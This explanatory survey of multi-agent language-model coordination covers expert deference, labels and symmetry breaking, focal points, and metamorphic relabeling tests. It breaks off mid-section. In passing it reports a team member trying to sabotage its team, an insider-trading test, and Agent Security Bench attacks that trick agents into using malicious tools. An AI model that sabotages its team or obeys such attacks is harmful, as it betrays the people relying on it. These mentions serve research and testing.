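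*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested teams whose members differed in ability. Four different models discussed each problem for four rounds and then voted. In one version, the prompt named the model with the most expertise on that problem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 100 problems per benchmark. The last column gives the estimated score for a team that always recognizes and follows its best member.

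| Benchmark | Expert not named | Expert named | Best member always followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 63 | 75 | 79.0 |

Across all 500 problems, naming the expert raised accuracy from 60.8% to 68.0%. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because the researchers chose each expert by checking which models had solved the problem. A working system has to use past performance to predict which models will solve it.

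Telling agents which of them is the expert doesn't guarantee that they will defer to it. In two tasks about ranking survival equipment, a team of older models made slightly larger errors relative to its expert when it was told which member was the expert. The transcripts show agents proposing a compromise between the expert's ranking and their own. Pappu and colleagues found that the same tendency to compromise protected teams from a member that tried to sabotage them.

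An agent's past behavior can be better evidence than its group membership. Chen had agents choose between a member of their own group who had been stingy to them and an outsider who had been generous. Eleven of the 15 OpenAI models favored the outsider, while the four smallest favored the member of their own group.

Anonymizing peers can prevent agents from using their records, because an agent needs to recognize whose record it is. When Chen hid the group labels but kept the old handles, Claude Haiku 4.5 still showed 6.6 points of favoritism because it remembered who belonged to which group. New handles reduced this to 0.1 points, but also stopped the agent from recognizing individuals who had treated it well or badly.

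Knowing its peers' model families can also help an agent decide how much weight to give their agreement. Three copies of one model may share the same mistake, so their agreement should count for less than agreement among three different models. An agent can't make this adjustment without knowing the families, but the software that combines the answers can make it instead.

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* recommends that the controlling software keep each model's identity for assigning work and finding faults, and show the agents only descriptions of abilities that matter for the task. Agents may still need individual handles to divide up work. The paper did not test these descriptions, and since agents formed camps around colors, they might also do so around a description that several of them share.

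## When do agents need labels to divide up work?

Agents that run the same model and see the same information tend to make the same choice, which is a problem when they have to do different things. A label such as "agent 1" can distinguish them, even though it carries no information about the task. To divide the work, the agents also need a shared rule for who does what. In one set of experiments at temperature 0, copies of a model that had labels but no rule never finished a task that required them to split up. Copies with the rule but no labels finished it once in 150 attempts, and copies with both finished it every time.

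Making identical agents act differently is called symmetry breaking. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, point to a 2024 video of two Waymo robotaxis that met at a narrow passage. Each waited for the other to go first, so neither got through.

### Why identical agents stay identical

The classic argument comes from Dana Angluin's 1980 paper *Local and Global Properties in Networks of Processors*. In its simplest case, agents form a ring, and each can send messages to its left and right neighbors. The agents have no names, start in the same state and run the same program, which makes no random choices. They all act simultaneously in rounds. They must elect a leader, which means exactly one of them must end up declaring "I am the leader".

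Let s_i(t) be the state of agent i after t rounds. An agent in state s sends the message L(s) to its left and R(s) to its right. Agent i therefore receives R(s_{i−1}(t)) from its left neighbor and L(s_{i+1}(t)) from its right neighbor, and its next state is

s_i(t+1) = F(s_i(t), R(s_{i−1}(t)), L(s_{i+1}(t))),

where F is the program they all share. At the start, every agent is in the same state. Now suppose that after t rounds they are all still in one state, s(t). Then every agent sends the same messages, receives the same messages and computes the same F(s(t), R(s(t)), L(s(t))). They are all in the same state after round t + 1 too, and by induction after every later round. If one agent ever declares itself leader, they all do so in the same round.

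The argument holds for any program F, so a cleverer program or more messages cannot help. Names can break the symmetry because they give the agents different starting states. For example, if the names are numbers, each agent can pass on the lowest number it has seen, and the agent with the lowest number becomes the leader. Random choices also work. If two agents flip coins until their results differ, the chance that they are still tied after ten flips each is less than 0.1%. An uneven network can also break the symmetry, since the agent at the center of a star has more neighbors than the others.

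### Copies of one model that collide

Language models at temperature 0 come close to Angluin's identical agents. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, gave two copies of a Qwen model eight colored balls to collect in at most ten steps. In each step, both agents choose a ball at the same time, without exchanging messages. In the competitive version, an agent gets a ball only if the other does not choose it. In the cooperative version, both agents must choose a ball in the same step to get it. A mixed version has four balls of each kind. The same rules apply to drones surveying a grid and robots searching an apartment.

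At temperature 0, the agents never completed the competitive version with the balls, whether they had identical prompts or were called "Leader" and "Follower". These labels don't specify which balls belong to whom. Both agents reached for the same obvious ball, collided, changed their choice in the same way and collided again.

Asking each agent to predict what the other will do, known as theory of mind, helps less than one might expect. If each agent predicts that the other will take red, both take blue. In the competitive version, agents predicted their partner's choice correctly only about 30% of the time, and seeing the partner's earlier moves did not improve their accuracy.

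Yuan and colleagues also calculate how well agents could do by choosing at random. Suppose N agents choose independently among K targets, all with the same probabilities. Their chance of choosing N different targets is highest when every target is equally likely. The second agent then avoids the first one's target with probability 1 − 1/K, the third avoids both earlier targets with probability 1 − 2/K, and so on. The chance that they all differ is therefore at most

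(1 − 1/K) · (1 − 2/K) · … · (1 − (N − 1)/K).

If two agents each pick one of eight targets independently and uniformly at random, the chance that they pick different targets is 7/8. With five agents, the chance that all their picks differ is only about 21%. Two agents need at least four steps to collect eight balls, and their chance of finishing in four steps without a collision is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%.

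But a collision wastes only one step, and the agents have ten. By the same arithmetic, two agents choosing evenly at random among the remaining balls would have about a 98% chance of finishing in time. Real models without labels did much worse, completing only 11.3% of competitive episodes even at temperature 1.0 and with the full set of instructions described below. Raising the temperature is a poor way to make their choices random, probably because the model still favors the same few targets.

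Dice would not help in the cooperative version, where the agents need to choose the same ball, because two agents choosing evenly among eight balls would agree only one time in eight. Choosing the same ball more often means choosing different balls less often, so two agents with the same probabilities can't be good at both tasks unless they change those probabilities between tasks.

### How a label becomes a division of work

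Yuan and colleagues' method, also called Theory of Scene, is a set of instructions added to each agent's prompt. The agent first describes what it sees. It then decides whether the labels already give each agent its own part of the work or all the agents are working on the same targets. Next it decides what each target requires. If a target needs everyone, all the agents take the first such target in an agreed order. If only one agent can take a target, the agents split the targets by label. If the work has stages, each agent takes the stage that matches its label.

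In one mixed episode, both agents planned to start with red, the first two-agent ball on the list. When only single-agent balls remained, the Leader took orange, the first one listed.

The table gives the share of episodes that agents finished at a temperature of 0.7, with 150 episodes in each version. All the agents had the labels "Leader" and "Follower", and those using theory of mind received the same inputs as those using Theory of Scene.

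| Instructions | Competitive | Cooperative | Mixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason, then take the most useful action | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% | 64.7% |
| Theory of mind | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% | 71.1% |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

Yuan and colleagues tested what the label contributes by keeping the Theory of Scene instructions and changing only the labels. These are the results at temperature 0.

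| Labels | Competitive | Cooperative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 100% | 8.0% |
| "A0" and "A1" | 92.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| "Leader" and "Follower" | 100% | 100% | 100% |

As Angluin's argument predicts, the agents need labels only when they have to act differently. The single success without labels probably came from small variations in the model's replies, which temperature 0 doesn't fully prevent. "A0" and "Leader" distinguish the agents equally well in principle, but the ordinary words worked better in the competitive version. One likely reason is that a leader naturally goes first. At a temperature of 0.7, both pairs of labels reached 99.3%.

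The results show that labels and a rule can work together, but Yuan and colleagues gave the agents the rule, which was to split the list by label. They also designed the test, and the agents' instructions describe the same kinds of target that appear in it. The advantage was smaller on Overcooked, an existing cooking game in which two agents share a kitchen. Agents using Theory of Scene served 1.67 times as many dishes as agents with the simplest instructions, compared with 1.49 times for the best alternative.

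### When the order of the list divides the work

Position effects, which make exam answers unreliable, can help agents coordinate. Agents with the simplest instructions tend to choose whatever is first on the list. If both see the same order, they usually choose the same target, which explains their 96.7% success in the cooperative version. When Yuan and colleagues reversed the list for one of the two agents, success rose from 40.7% to 94.7% in the competitive version and fell to zero in the cooperative one.

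Theory of Scene performed better with the reversed list, finishing 99.3% of competitive episodes, 93.3% of cooperative ones and 83.3% of mixed ones. Because the agents no longer saw the same order, they often sorted the names alphabetically instead.

Alphabetical order works only if the agents see the same names and sort them the same way. Hayler and colleagues note that "cat" comes before "dog" in English, but "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat) in German. If two agents read the same task in different languages, sorting could lead them to opposite choices.

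### Training agents not to rely on arbitrary labels

Agents from different developers may not share a rule for dividing up work. In zero-shot coordination, agents have to work together without having practiced together or agreed on anything specific to the task. Developers usually train cooperative teams through self-play, in which an agent practices with copies of itself. The copies can settle on an arbitrary convention that works perfectly between them but fails with other agents.

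Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) proposed a remedy in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. During training, the software relabels the game for one of the partners in ways that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. If π₁ and π₂ are the two partners' policies and φ is such a relabeling, other-play looks for the policies that maximize

average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where J is the team's expected reward. A convention that depends on arbitrary labels fails under most relabelings, so training steers the agents away from it.

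In a standard example, two players each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. In self-play, the players might settle on the third lever and get 1 point every time. But the nine 1-point levers differ only in their labels, so under other-play a partner who chooses "the third lever" could be pulling any of the nine. The players would match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. The 0.9-point lever is the only one with its reward, so relabeling can't swap it with another, and other-play chooses it.

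### Cat and Dog

Hayler and colleagues tested whether language models reason in this way without special training. One of their tests is Cat and Dog, a game from earlier research in which two players share all rewards. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, who is behind a wall, has to guess which. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off without losing points, or she can give up 5 points to remove the wall.

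| What Alice does | What Bob does | Joint reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the game | Nothing | 1 |
| Removes the wall | Names the animal, which is now visible | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Turns the light on or leaves it off | Guesses correctly | 10 |
| Turns the light on or leaves it off | Guesses wrong | −10 |
| Turns the light on or leaves it off | Declines to guess | 0.5 |

If both players know that a lit bulb means "cat", they always earn 10 points. But players who have never agreed on a meaning can't tell whether it means "cat" or "dog", so Bob has to guess. If he is right with probability q, using the light earns 10q − 10(1 − q) points on average. That is more than the certain 5 points from removing the wall only if q is above 75%, so strangers should remove the wall.

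Many models used the light anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that neither meaning was better but settled on "on means cat" as the usual one. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "on means dog" the natural convention. Several models turned the light on no matter which animal they saw, so their signal carried no information.

Renaming the signals also changed what models did, although the rewards stayed the same. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with a red and a blue light, GPT models removed the wall more often, while two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed it less often. Translating the game into German also changed some models' choices. Each estimate comes from 100 replies to the same situation.

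Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy made the results worse. GPT-5.2 had removed the wall about 75% of the time as Alice, but after being told this, it did so only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned the light on for either animal. It acted as if a copy would follow the same convention, although it didn't follow one consistently itself.

Newer models aren't reliably better. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall at most 11% of the time. Claude Opus 5 never removed it at low reasoning effort but did 74% of the time at high effort.

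### The cost of avoiding arbitrary conventions

Hayler and colleagues' remedy is to give agents a short shared instruction to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. Agents are told to check whether an equivalent convention could replace the one in use and whether the players could swap roles. With this instruction, every pairing of four models, including Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, earned exactly 5 points in every game of Cat and Dog. Each pairing played only five games.

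The same caution can prevent agents from forming a useful convention. In a ten-round game with a similar structure, players can learn what each signal means. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points out of a possible 100 without the instruction. With it, they took the safe option in every round, so they averaged 50.

The instruction also makes it harder for agents to divide up work when one of them has to go first and the choice of which one is arbitrary. In another game, two players have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. With the instruction, Grok's failures rose from 14% to 30% of games, as each player waited for the other to go first. When Yuan and colleagues gave agents the instruction in the mixed version of their task, the agents finished 36.0% of episodes, compared with 56.7% with the simplest instructions.

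### Names that stand out

Some labels stand out enough to make a convention unnecessary. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" for an option that people choose because it seems the obvious one. When two people try to name the same number from 1 to 100, they often say 1, 50 or 100.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on 28 questions from an earlier experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question offers a few options, and players score only if they choose the same one. The paper measures success as the chance that two randomly chosen players match, multiplied by the number of options. With five options, random choice gives about 1 and perfect agreement gives 5.

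The main comparison combined seven open-weight models from different families. When told to coordinate, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Models from the same family agreed more with one another, and on the Nottingham questions the Llama models scored 2.50, compared with 2.18 for people.

Models and people sometimes found different options obvious. Asked to choose among five times of the week, most people chose Saturday night, while the models were split between two answers. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly chose 2000 when picking freely or guessing a partner's choice, but many models chose 1979, the only prime number. When told that they and their partner were from Nottingham, the models nearly always chose Saturday night, which raised their score on the times of the week to 4.74.

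More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then picked the first option. Aharon and colleagues had shuffled the options, so the first one varied between runs. As with Yuan and colleagues' reversed lists, position helps agents coordinate only if they all see the same order.

Whether a model should use such cues depends on whether its partner notices them too. In another game that Hayler and colleagues tested, programs written by different models matched the letters A and C with the numbers 1 and 2. The programs averaged 9.5 points out of 10, while the safe strategy would have earned 8. Other-play ignores the familiar order of letters and numbers, so it would have ruled out this convention.

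A group can also create its own focal point through repeated play. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired agents from a population and rewarded each pair for choosing the same name from a list. The whole population came to use one name, although no agent was in charge. Populations could favor a particular name even when individual agents had shown no preference, so testing agents one at a time may not reveal which convention a group will adopt.

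### Electing a leader by sending messages

Messages make coordination easier, but by Angluin's argument they don't break symmetry by themselves. *AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested networks of 4, 8 or 16 agents that could message only their neighbors. Every agent had a unique name, such as Emily or Zach, so Angluin's limit did not apply. The agents could, for instance, have chosen the one whose name came first alphabetically as leader.

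In the leader election, each agent had to say at the end whether it was the leader, and the agents succeeded if exactly one said yes. In the second task, coloring, the agents had to divide themselves into groups so that no two neighbors were in the same group. A real team might use such a division to give neighboring agents different jobs.

| Model | Leader election | Coloring |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 39% |
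| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96% | 58% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 62% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 38% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19% | 14% |

Most of these models were much better at choosing one leader than at dividing the whole group. Larger networks were harder, and Gemini 2.0 Flash almost never succeeded at any task with 100 agents. All of these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

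The transcripts show why coloring is difficult. All the agents send messages at the same time, so those that react in the same way can collide again, as the ball collectors did. In one run, several agents proposed Group 2, noticed the conflict and moved together to Group 3. In another, an agent called Henry announced a priority of 42 and asked for the others' numbers to break the tie. This was a sensible use of randomness, but two agents chose 17, and some agents then ignored the order.

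Grötschla and colleagues measured how well agents with names coordinate. They did not run the tasks without names or with duplicate names, so their results don't show how much the names helped.

### When a label should decide

A label is a good way to break a tie between agents when it doesn't matter who does which job, as long as they all follow the same assignment. For example, either the Leader or the Follower can pick up the orange ball. Swapping their labels should swap their jobs without changing how many balls they collect. If the group does better when the agents are called "Leader" and "Follower" than when they are called "A0" and "A1", the labels are affecting more than the assignment.

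Each agent should have its own label, because labels that several agents share can split a group into factions, as happened in the voting games. In many systems, the controlling software can assign each job directly, so the agents don't have to divide the work themselves. In Yuan and colleagues' setting, agents have neither messages nor a fixed assignment, so labels matter more there than in most teams.

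Labels are a poor basis for assigning jobs if the agents differ in ability, and they can be unfair when some jobs are better than others. Yuan and colleagues describe a case with 100 agents that harvest from a shared pool of 100 units. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to a maximum of 100, so they can take only 50 units per round without shrinking the pool. Agents can take only whole units, so if each takes at most one, half of them have to take nothing. A rule that lets the 50 agents with the lowest numbers harvest would preserve the pool, but the same agents would go without in every round. Alternating between odd-numbered and even-numbered agents would also preserve the pool, and it would share the harvest evenly.

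The same concern applies when an AI system chooses between people. If two equally qualified applicants are competing for one interview, the system has to break the tie. Choosing the name that comes first in the alphabet would be consistent, but would favor the same people at every employer that used the rule. A random draw, like the one Blankenstein and colleagues used to choose among suitable tools, gives both applicants the same chance.

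## How can sensitivity to relabeling be tested?

The basic test is to change only the labels, match each of the model's answers to the content it refers to, and measure the share of decisions that changed. The tester then subtracts the share that changes when the model gets the identical input again. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so it works for exam questions, job applications and groups of agents.

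### A test in five steps

Suppose a company's model sorts customer messages into billing, technical and other. The prompt lists these options as A, B and C and defines each one. A test of whether the letters affect the model's choices has five steps.

1. State which label should not matter, and why. Here the definitions explain the options, so the letters only identify them. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, recommend declaring this before the first run, because it depends on the claim under test. A claim about an agent and its set of tools covers every order of the tools. A claim about a product that always lists them in one order covers only that order.
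2. Build the relabeled inputs. Exchange the letters everywhere they occur, including in worked examples, and change nothing else. Make all the replacements at once, because changing every A to B and then every B to A leaves no B at all.
3. Translate each answer back into content. If billing was A and is now B, a model that returns A and then B has made the same decision twice.
4. Compare the answers case by case as well as on average.
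5. Send the original inputs again and count how many decisions change without any relabeling. This is the noise floor.

Without the last step, random variation can be mistaken for a real effect. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a multi-agent system that ranks possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. The researchers reran it without agents that act only after the ranking is finished and so could not affect it. The share of 624 patients whose correct diagnosis was ranked first still changed by up to 2.4 percentage points, because the ranking model's answers varied from run to run.

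### Tests that need no correct answer

Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. According to de Zarzà and colleagues, Chen and colleagues introduced it in 1998 for programs whose correct output is unknown. The tester states a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the output should respond to a known change in the input. For example, a program that computes sines should return the same number for x and for π − x. If the two results differ, the tester knows the program has an error without having to know the correct sine.

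Ribeiro and colleagues brought such tests into language processing in 2020 with CheckList, a method for testing how language models behave. Its invariance tests change an input in a way that should leave the output the same. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes similar tests for agents. They check that reordering an agent's tools does not change its final result on a task with a clear solution, and that reordering the documents it retrieves does not change the facts in its answer.

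If a question has one right answer and the model gives two different answers under different labels, at least one is wrong. Matching answers prove less, because the model can give the same wrong answer both times.

Apparent failures also need checking. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports roughly 560,000 tests of 36 metamorphic relations on GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2. The researchers examined 937 apparent violations by hand and found that only about 62% were real. Some changes to the input had altered its meaning, and some pairs of answers differed in wording but were both acceptable. Swapping option letters avoids most of these problems, because the content stays the same and software can compare the choices exactly.

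### Agents under meaning-preserving changes

In March 2026, de Zarzà and colleagues applied metamorphic testing to seven open-weight models working as reasoning agents. They used 19 problems from eight fields, including physics, economics and biology. Each problem appeared in eight versions:

- unchanged
- paraphrased
- with its facts in a different order
- with added explanation
- shortened
- framed as an academic exercise
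- framed as a business task
- with a contrasting scenario added

The researchers scored each solution by how similar its text was to a reference solution, with 1 as the closest match. A solution counted as stable if its score differed from the score on the original problem by less than 0.05.

| Model | Stable answers | Average size of score change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 79.6% | 0.049 |
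| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 69.7% | 0.072 |
| Hermes-4-405B | 67.1% | 0.109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.1% | 0.107 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.5% | 0.143 |
| Hermes-4-70B | 50.7% | 0.086 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27.0% | 0.211 |

Reordering the facts is the change most like relabeling. It lowered the average score by 0.171 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.270 for gpt-oss-20b. The contrasting scenario lowered every model's score, by up to 0.449, but it adds potentially misleading material, and De Zarzà and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly preserve meaning.

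They conclude that smaller models are more stable than larger ones in the same family. Their figures clearly support this only for Qwen3. In the gpt-oss family, the larger model was more stable on both measures, and in the Hermes family, the two measures give conflicting results.

The study also has no usable baseline for random variation. The models ran at temperature 0.7 and answered each version only once, so some of the instability would have appeared even if the researchers had just repeated the original problems. The score is another weakness, because a solution can closely resemble the reference and still end with the wrong number.

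### Which orders to try

A list of k options has k! possible orders, which quickly becomes too many to test.

| Number of options | All orders | Cyclic rotations | Original and reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 10 | 2 |

Rotating the list requires only as many orderings as there are options and puts every option in every position once, but each option keeps the same neighbors if the list is treated as a circle. With four options, there are 12 ways for one option to come directly after another. The rotations of (a, b, c, d) contain only four (b after a, c after b, d after c and a after d). With ten options, rotations contain only 10 of the 90 possible pairs.

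The *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) points out that neighbors can matter because the model processes the options together. Four other orders cover all 12 neighbor pairs without adding runs: (a, b, d, c), (b, c, a, d), (c, d, b, a) and (d, a, c, b). Each option still appears once in each position. Statisticians call this a balanced Latin square, and one with k orders exists for every even k. This design does not cover every arrangement of three or more options, so it can still miss some effects.

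A random sample of orders has no such systematic gap, but it can miss rare effects. If a model changes its answer in 10% of all orders, a sample of ten has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of including at least one of those orders. A sample of 30 raises the chance to 96%.

*Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (Goliakova, Renard and colleagues, 2025) compared these choices. The researchers ran ten small models on 17 tasks with two to five options, using every possible order. Flip rates from k rotations or k random orders predicted more than 90% of the variation in the all-orders flip rate across models and tasks. Flip rates from two random orders were much less reliable predictors. Rotations therefore work well for comparing models, although they understate how often each model flips.

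Rotations also give a simple measure of a model's preference for a position. *BayesBench* (2026) averages the probability a model gives each position over all K rotations and subtracts 1/K. If the first of four positions gets 31% on average, its advantage is 6 percentage points.

The noise floor has to be measured with the same number of requests as the relabeling test. Suppose a model departs from its usual answer by chance in 2% of replies. Over ten requests, it will do so at least once on about 18% of questions, even if the order never changes. For this reason, Song and colleagues compared eight orders with eight repetitions.

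### The excess over plain repetition

Lukassen and colleagues call the effect that remains after subtracting the noise floor the excess. If c is the share of verdicts that change when the cue changes, and r is the share that change on plain repetition, then

E = c − r.

If 12% of verdicts change after two answers swap places and 7% change on repetition, the excess is 5 points.

The subtraction can change which judge model looks better. The typical typed decision model was steadier than the typical 2026 language model in eight of eleven tests when judged by c alone, but in only three when judged by the excess, because the typed models rarely changed a verdict by chance.

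The excess can slightly understate a cue's effect. With only two possible verdicts, a verdict that both the cue and chance reverse ends up where it started. If the cue reverses a share q of verdicts independently of chance, then

c = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r,

so E = q(1 − 2r). In the example, q is 5/0.86, or about 5.8%. Lukassen and colleagues still use the simple difference, because the cue and chance probably both affect close decisions most and so are not independent.

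#### The permutation test

An excess of 5 points could be due to chance. Suppose the figures come from 400 questions, so that 48 verdicts changed after the swap and 28 changed when the question was repeated. If 16 verdicts changed both times, 32 changed only after the swap and 12 only on repetition.

If the swap has no effect, a swapped prompt is just another repetition, so the two answers to each question are interchangeable. Lukassen and colleagues' permutation test exchanges them at random within each question and recalculates the excess, 10,000 times. The p-value is essentially the share of these shuffles in which the excess is at least as far from zero as the real one. Only the 44 questions that changed exactly once can affect the result, and a split at least as uneven as 32 to 12 would occur about 0.4% of the time if the swap had no effect.

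This shuffling test is much like McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues' hiring audit used, but it also works when each question has several changed versions. With three changed versions and one repetition, each shuffle picks one of the four answers at random to serve as the repetition. Shuffling only within questions keeps a few very unstable questions from distorting the comparison.

#### When an effect counts as a bias

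A significant excess may still be too small to matter. To exclude such effects, Lukassen and colleagues count an effect as a bias only if its whole 95% interval lies above 5 points. In the example, the interval runs from roughly 1.8 to 8.2 points, so the effect is significant but does not count as a bias. Of their 88 permutation tests on typed models, 81 were significant, but only 43 met the 5-point rule.

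The 5-point threshold is a matter of judgment. At that threshold, famous model names count as a bias in three of the eight typed models. They would count as one in seven models with a threshold of 2 points, and in only two with a threshold of 10.

#### When the excess is zero

An excess of zero doesn't prove that a label has no effect. Bounite and Iklassov give the example of a case that succeeds 50% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. Two runs under the first condition disagree half the time. A run under the first condition and a run under the second also disagree half the time, since 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. The excess is therefore zero, even though the second condition raises the success rate by 10 points.

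To find such an effect, a tester has to compare how often each outcome occurs over many runs. Reliably distinguishing a 50% rate from a 60% rate on a single case takes about 400 runs per condition.

Free text needs a similar comparison because two runs rarely produce identical wording. *Illusion* (2026) tests whether adding fake communication links changes what a group of agents produces. It runs the group several times with the links and several times without them, then checks whether texts from different conditions are less similar than texts from the same condition. The method corrects for small samples, which make the conditions look different even when they are not.

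### Renaming a whole group of agents

Agents in a group refer to each other by name, so the renaming has to be consistent. The tester draws one random bijection, a rule that gives each agent a unique new name, and the software applies it to prompts, messages, logs and tool arguments. If a log still has an agent's old name, the other agents get contradictory information, and the test measures their confusion rather than their sensitivity to names.

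After the run, the tester translates the names back and compares the outcomes. If agent_3 won the original election and was renamed agent_7 for the new one, agent_7 should win.

Zou and colleagues, whose result on renaming appeared at the start, give the conditions under which this must happen. Let S be the state of the whole group, D the agents' decisions and ξ the random draws. Let Γ apply the renaming to all of these, let σ(i) be the new name of agent i, and let g_i apply the renaming to what agent i sees and decides. The conditions are

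View_σ(i)(ΓS) = g_i View_i(S),

π(g_i ℓ) = g_i π(ℓ),

F(ΓS, ΓD; Γξ) = Γ F(S, D; ξ).

The first means that each agent sees the same situation as before, apart from the names. The second means that the shared policy π makes the same decision for any view ℓ, apart from the names. The third means that F, the software that carries out the decisions, treats all names alike. If the initial states also match, the two groups match after one round and, by induction, after every later round.

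Each condition concerns a part of the system that a tester can check separately. Sorting agents by number, for example, violates the third condition. If agents don't all act at the same time, the renaming must also cover undelivered messages, unfinished model calls and timers.

Each agent also has to keep the same random draws when the agents are relabeled. Users of commercial models often cannot control the randomness. In that case, only the frequencies of the outcomes should match, so the tester has to run each version repeatedly.

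Zou and colleagues tested the second condition by showing an agent the same situation under two sets of names and in different orders. With ordinary training, its two decisions agreed in substance 72.4% of the time. With extra training on relabeled examples, they agreed 95.2% of the time, but the complete outputs matched exactly only 90.3% of the time. Because a group makes many such decisions in one run, even rare failures could change the final outcome, so testing agents one at a time is not enough.

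If agents use their names to divide up work, as in the ball-collecting task, renaming them should change who does which job. The tester should then check whether the group still succeeds as often and as quickly.

Renaming agents is also different from moving them to other places in the input. *MAWAM* (2026), a model that controls several robots, has a separate test for each. One test moves all of a robot's data together to another place in the input, including its camera views, role and identity code. The model cannot pass this test exactly, because one of its components depends on position in the input. The other test changes only the identity code.

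### How tests can mislead

An average can stay the same while many decisions change. Bounite and Iklassov tested seven agents on Agent Security Bench, which measures how often an attack tricks an agent into using a malicious tool. Two runs with the same value of one Python setting gave identical results. Changing that setting reordered the tools and changed up to 17% of an agent's results, but the attacks' overall success rate moved by at most 5 points. A tester who only repeated the run with the same setting, or only compared success rates, would have missed most of the effect.

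The same can happen with judge models. Swapping the order of two answers changed 8% of Perplexity Decider's verdicts, beyond the changes expected by chance, but the changes went equally in both directions, so its average preference for either position was zero.

*Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (2026) studies groups of models and redraws the letter labels at random for every request, so that a preference for one letter cancels out on average. This makes the group results reliable, but a single decision may still depend on which letter was drawn.

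Easy cases can hide an effect because of the ceiling on flip rates described earlier. Close cases are better for detecting an effect, but their flip rate will be higher than in ordinary use. To estimate how many real decisions would change, a tester needs a sample of real cases.

A bias can also look like good judgment if the cue always appears in the same place. The original CALM data always listed the better answer first, so a judge that preferred the first answer would have seemed accurate. Lukassen and colleagues shuffled the order to prevent this. They found that adding an invented citation to the worse answer raised the typical typed model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, while adding one to the better answer lowered it to 41%. In both cases the citation made the models less likely to choose the answer it was attached to, but a test with citations only on the worse answers would have made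 this look like an improvement.

Using too few names per group can make a difference between individual names look like a difference between groups. In the insider-trading test, Llama's rates for the four company names have a standard deviation of about 21 points. If a tester randomly assigned one such name to each of two groups, the groups' rates would typically differ by about 21 × √2, or 30 points. With 20 names in each group, the typical difference would be about 7 points. Running the same two names thousands more times would not reduce the 30-point difference.

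A careless relabeling can change the question. Replacing every "A" with "B" turns "vitamin A" into "vitamin B", and replacing every "agent_1" also alters "agent_12". A model that changes its answer after such a mistake may be responding correctly to different content. Software should replace only the labels, and a person should read a sample of the relabeled inputs, especially those where the decision changed.

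## How can invariance be enforced, and what does it cost?

Developers who can retrain a model can make its choices independent of option order, with almost no loss of accuracy or speed, by having it read the options as a set instead of a list. People who can only send prompts can ask a question in several orders and combine the answers, which takes more model calls and removes only part of the effect of order. They can also sort the options, which makes the answers repeatable but still lets position influence them. None of these methods stops an option's name from affecting the choice.

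### Combining answers from several orders

Permutation averaging means asking the same question with its options in several orders, matching each answer to its content and combining the results. In this invented example, a model strongly favors whichever option comes first. The table gives its probabilities for all four rotations of the options when asked which planet is largest.

| Order shown | Jupiter | Mars | Venus | Earth |
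|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter, Mars, Venus, Earth | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Earth, Jupiter, Mars, Venus | 26% | 13% | 13% | 48% |
| Venus, Earth, Jupiter, Mars | 26% | 13% | 48% | 13% |
| Mars, Venus, Earth, Jupiter | 26% | 48% | 13% | 13% |
| Average | 37% | 21% | 21% | 21% |

The model picks the first planet every time, so a majority vote ends in a four-way tie. Averaging the probabilities gives Jupiter, because every planet comes first once and Jupiter gets the most probability in the other positions.

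Much the same happened when Khan and colleagues asked their compressed model a question about a power failure. The model answered A in all four rotations of the options, so each option got one vote. The correct answer still had the highest average probability, at 38% against 24% for the runner-up.

Averaging also brought the small models' confidence closer to their accuracy. The uncompressed Qwen3-0.6B gave its chosen answer an average probability of 68% but was right only 49% of the time. Averaging over four rotations lowered its confidence to 58% and raised its accuracy to 55%.

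### Why rotations leave some of the effect

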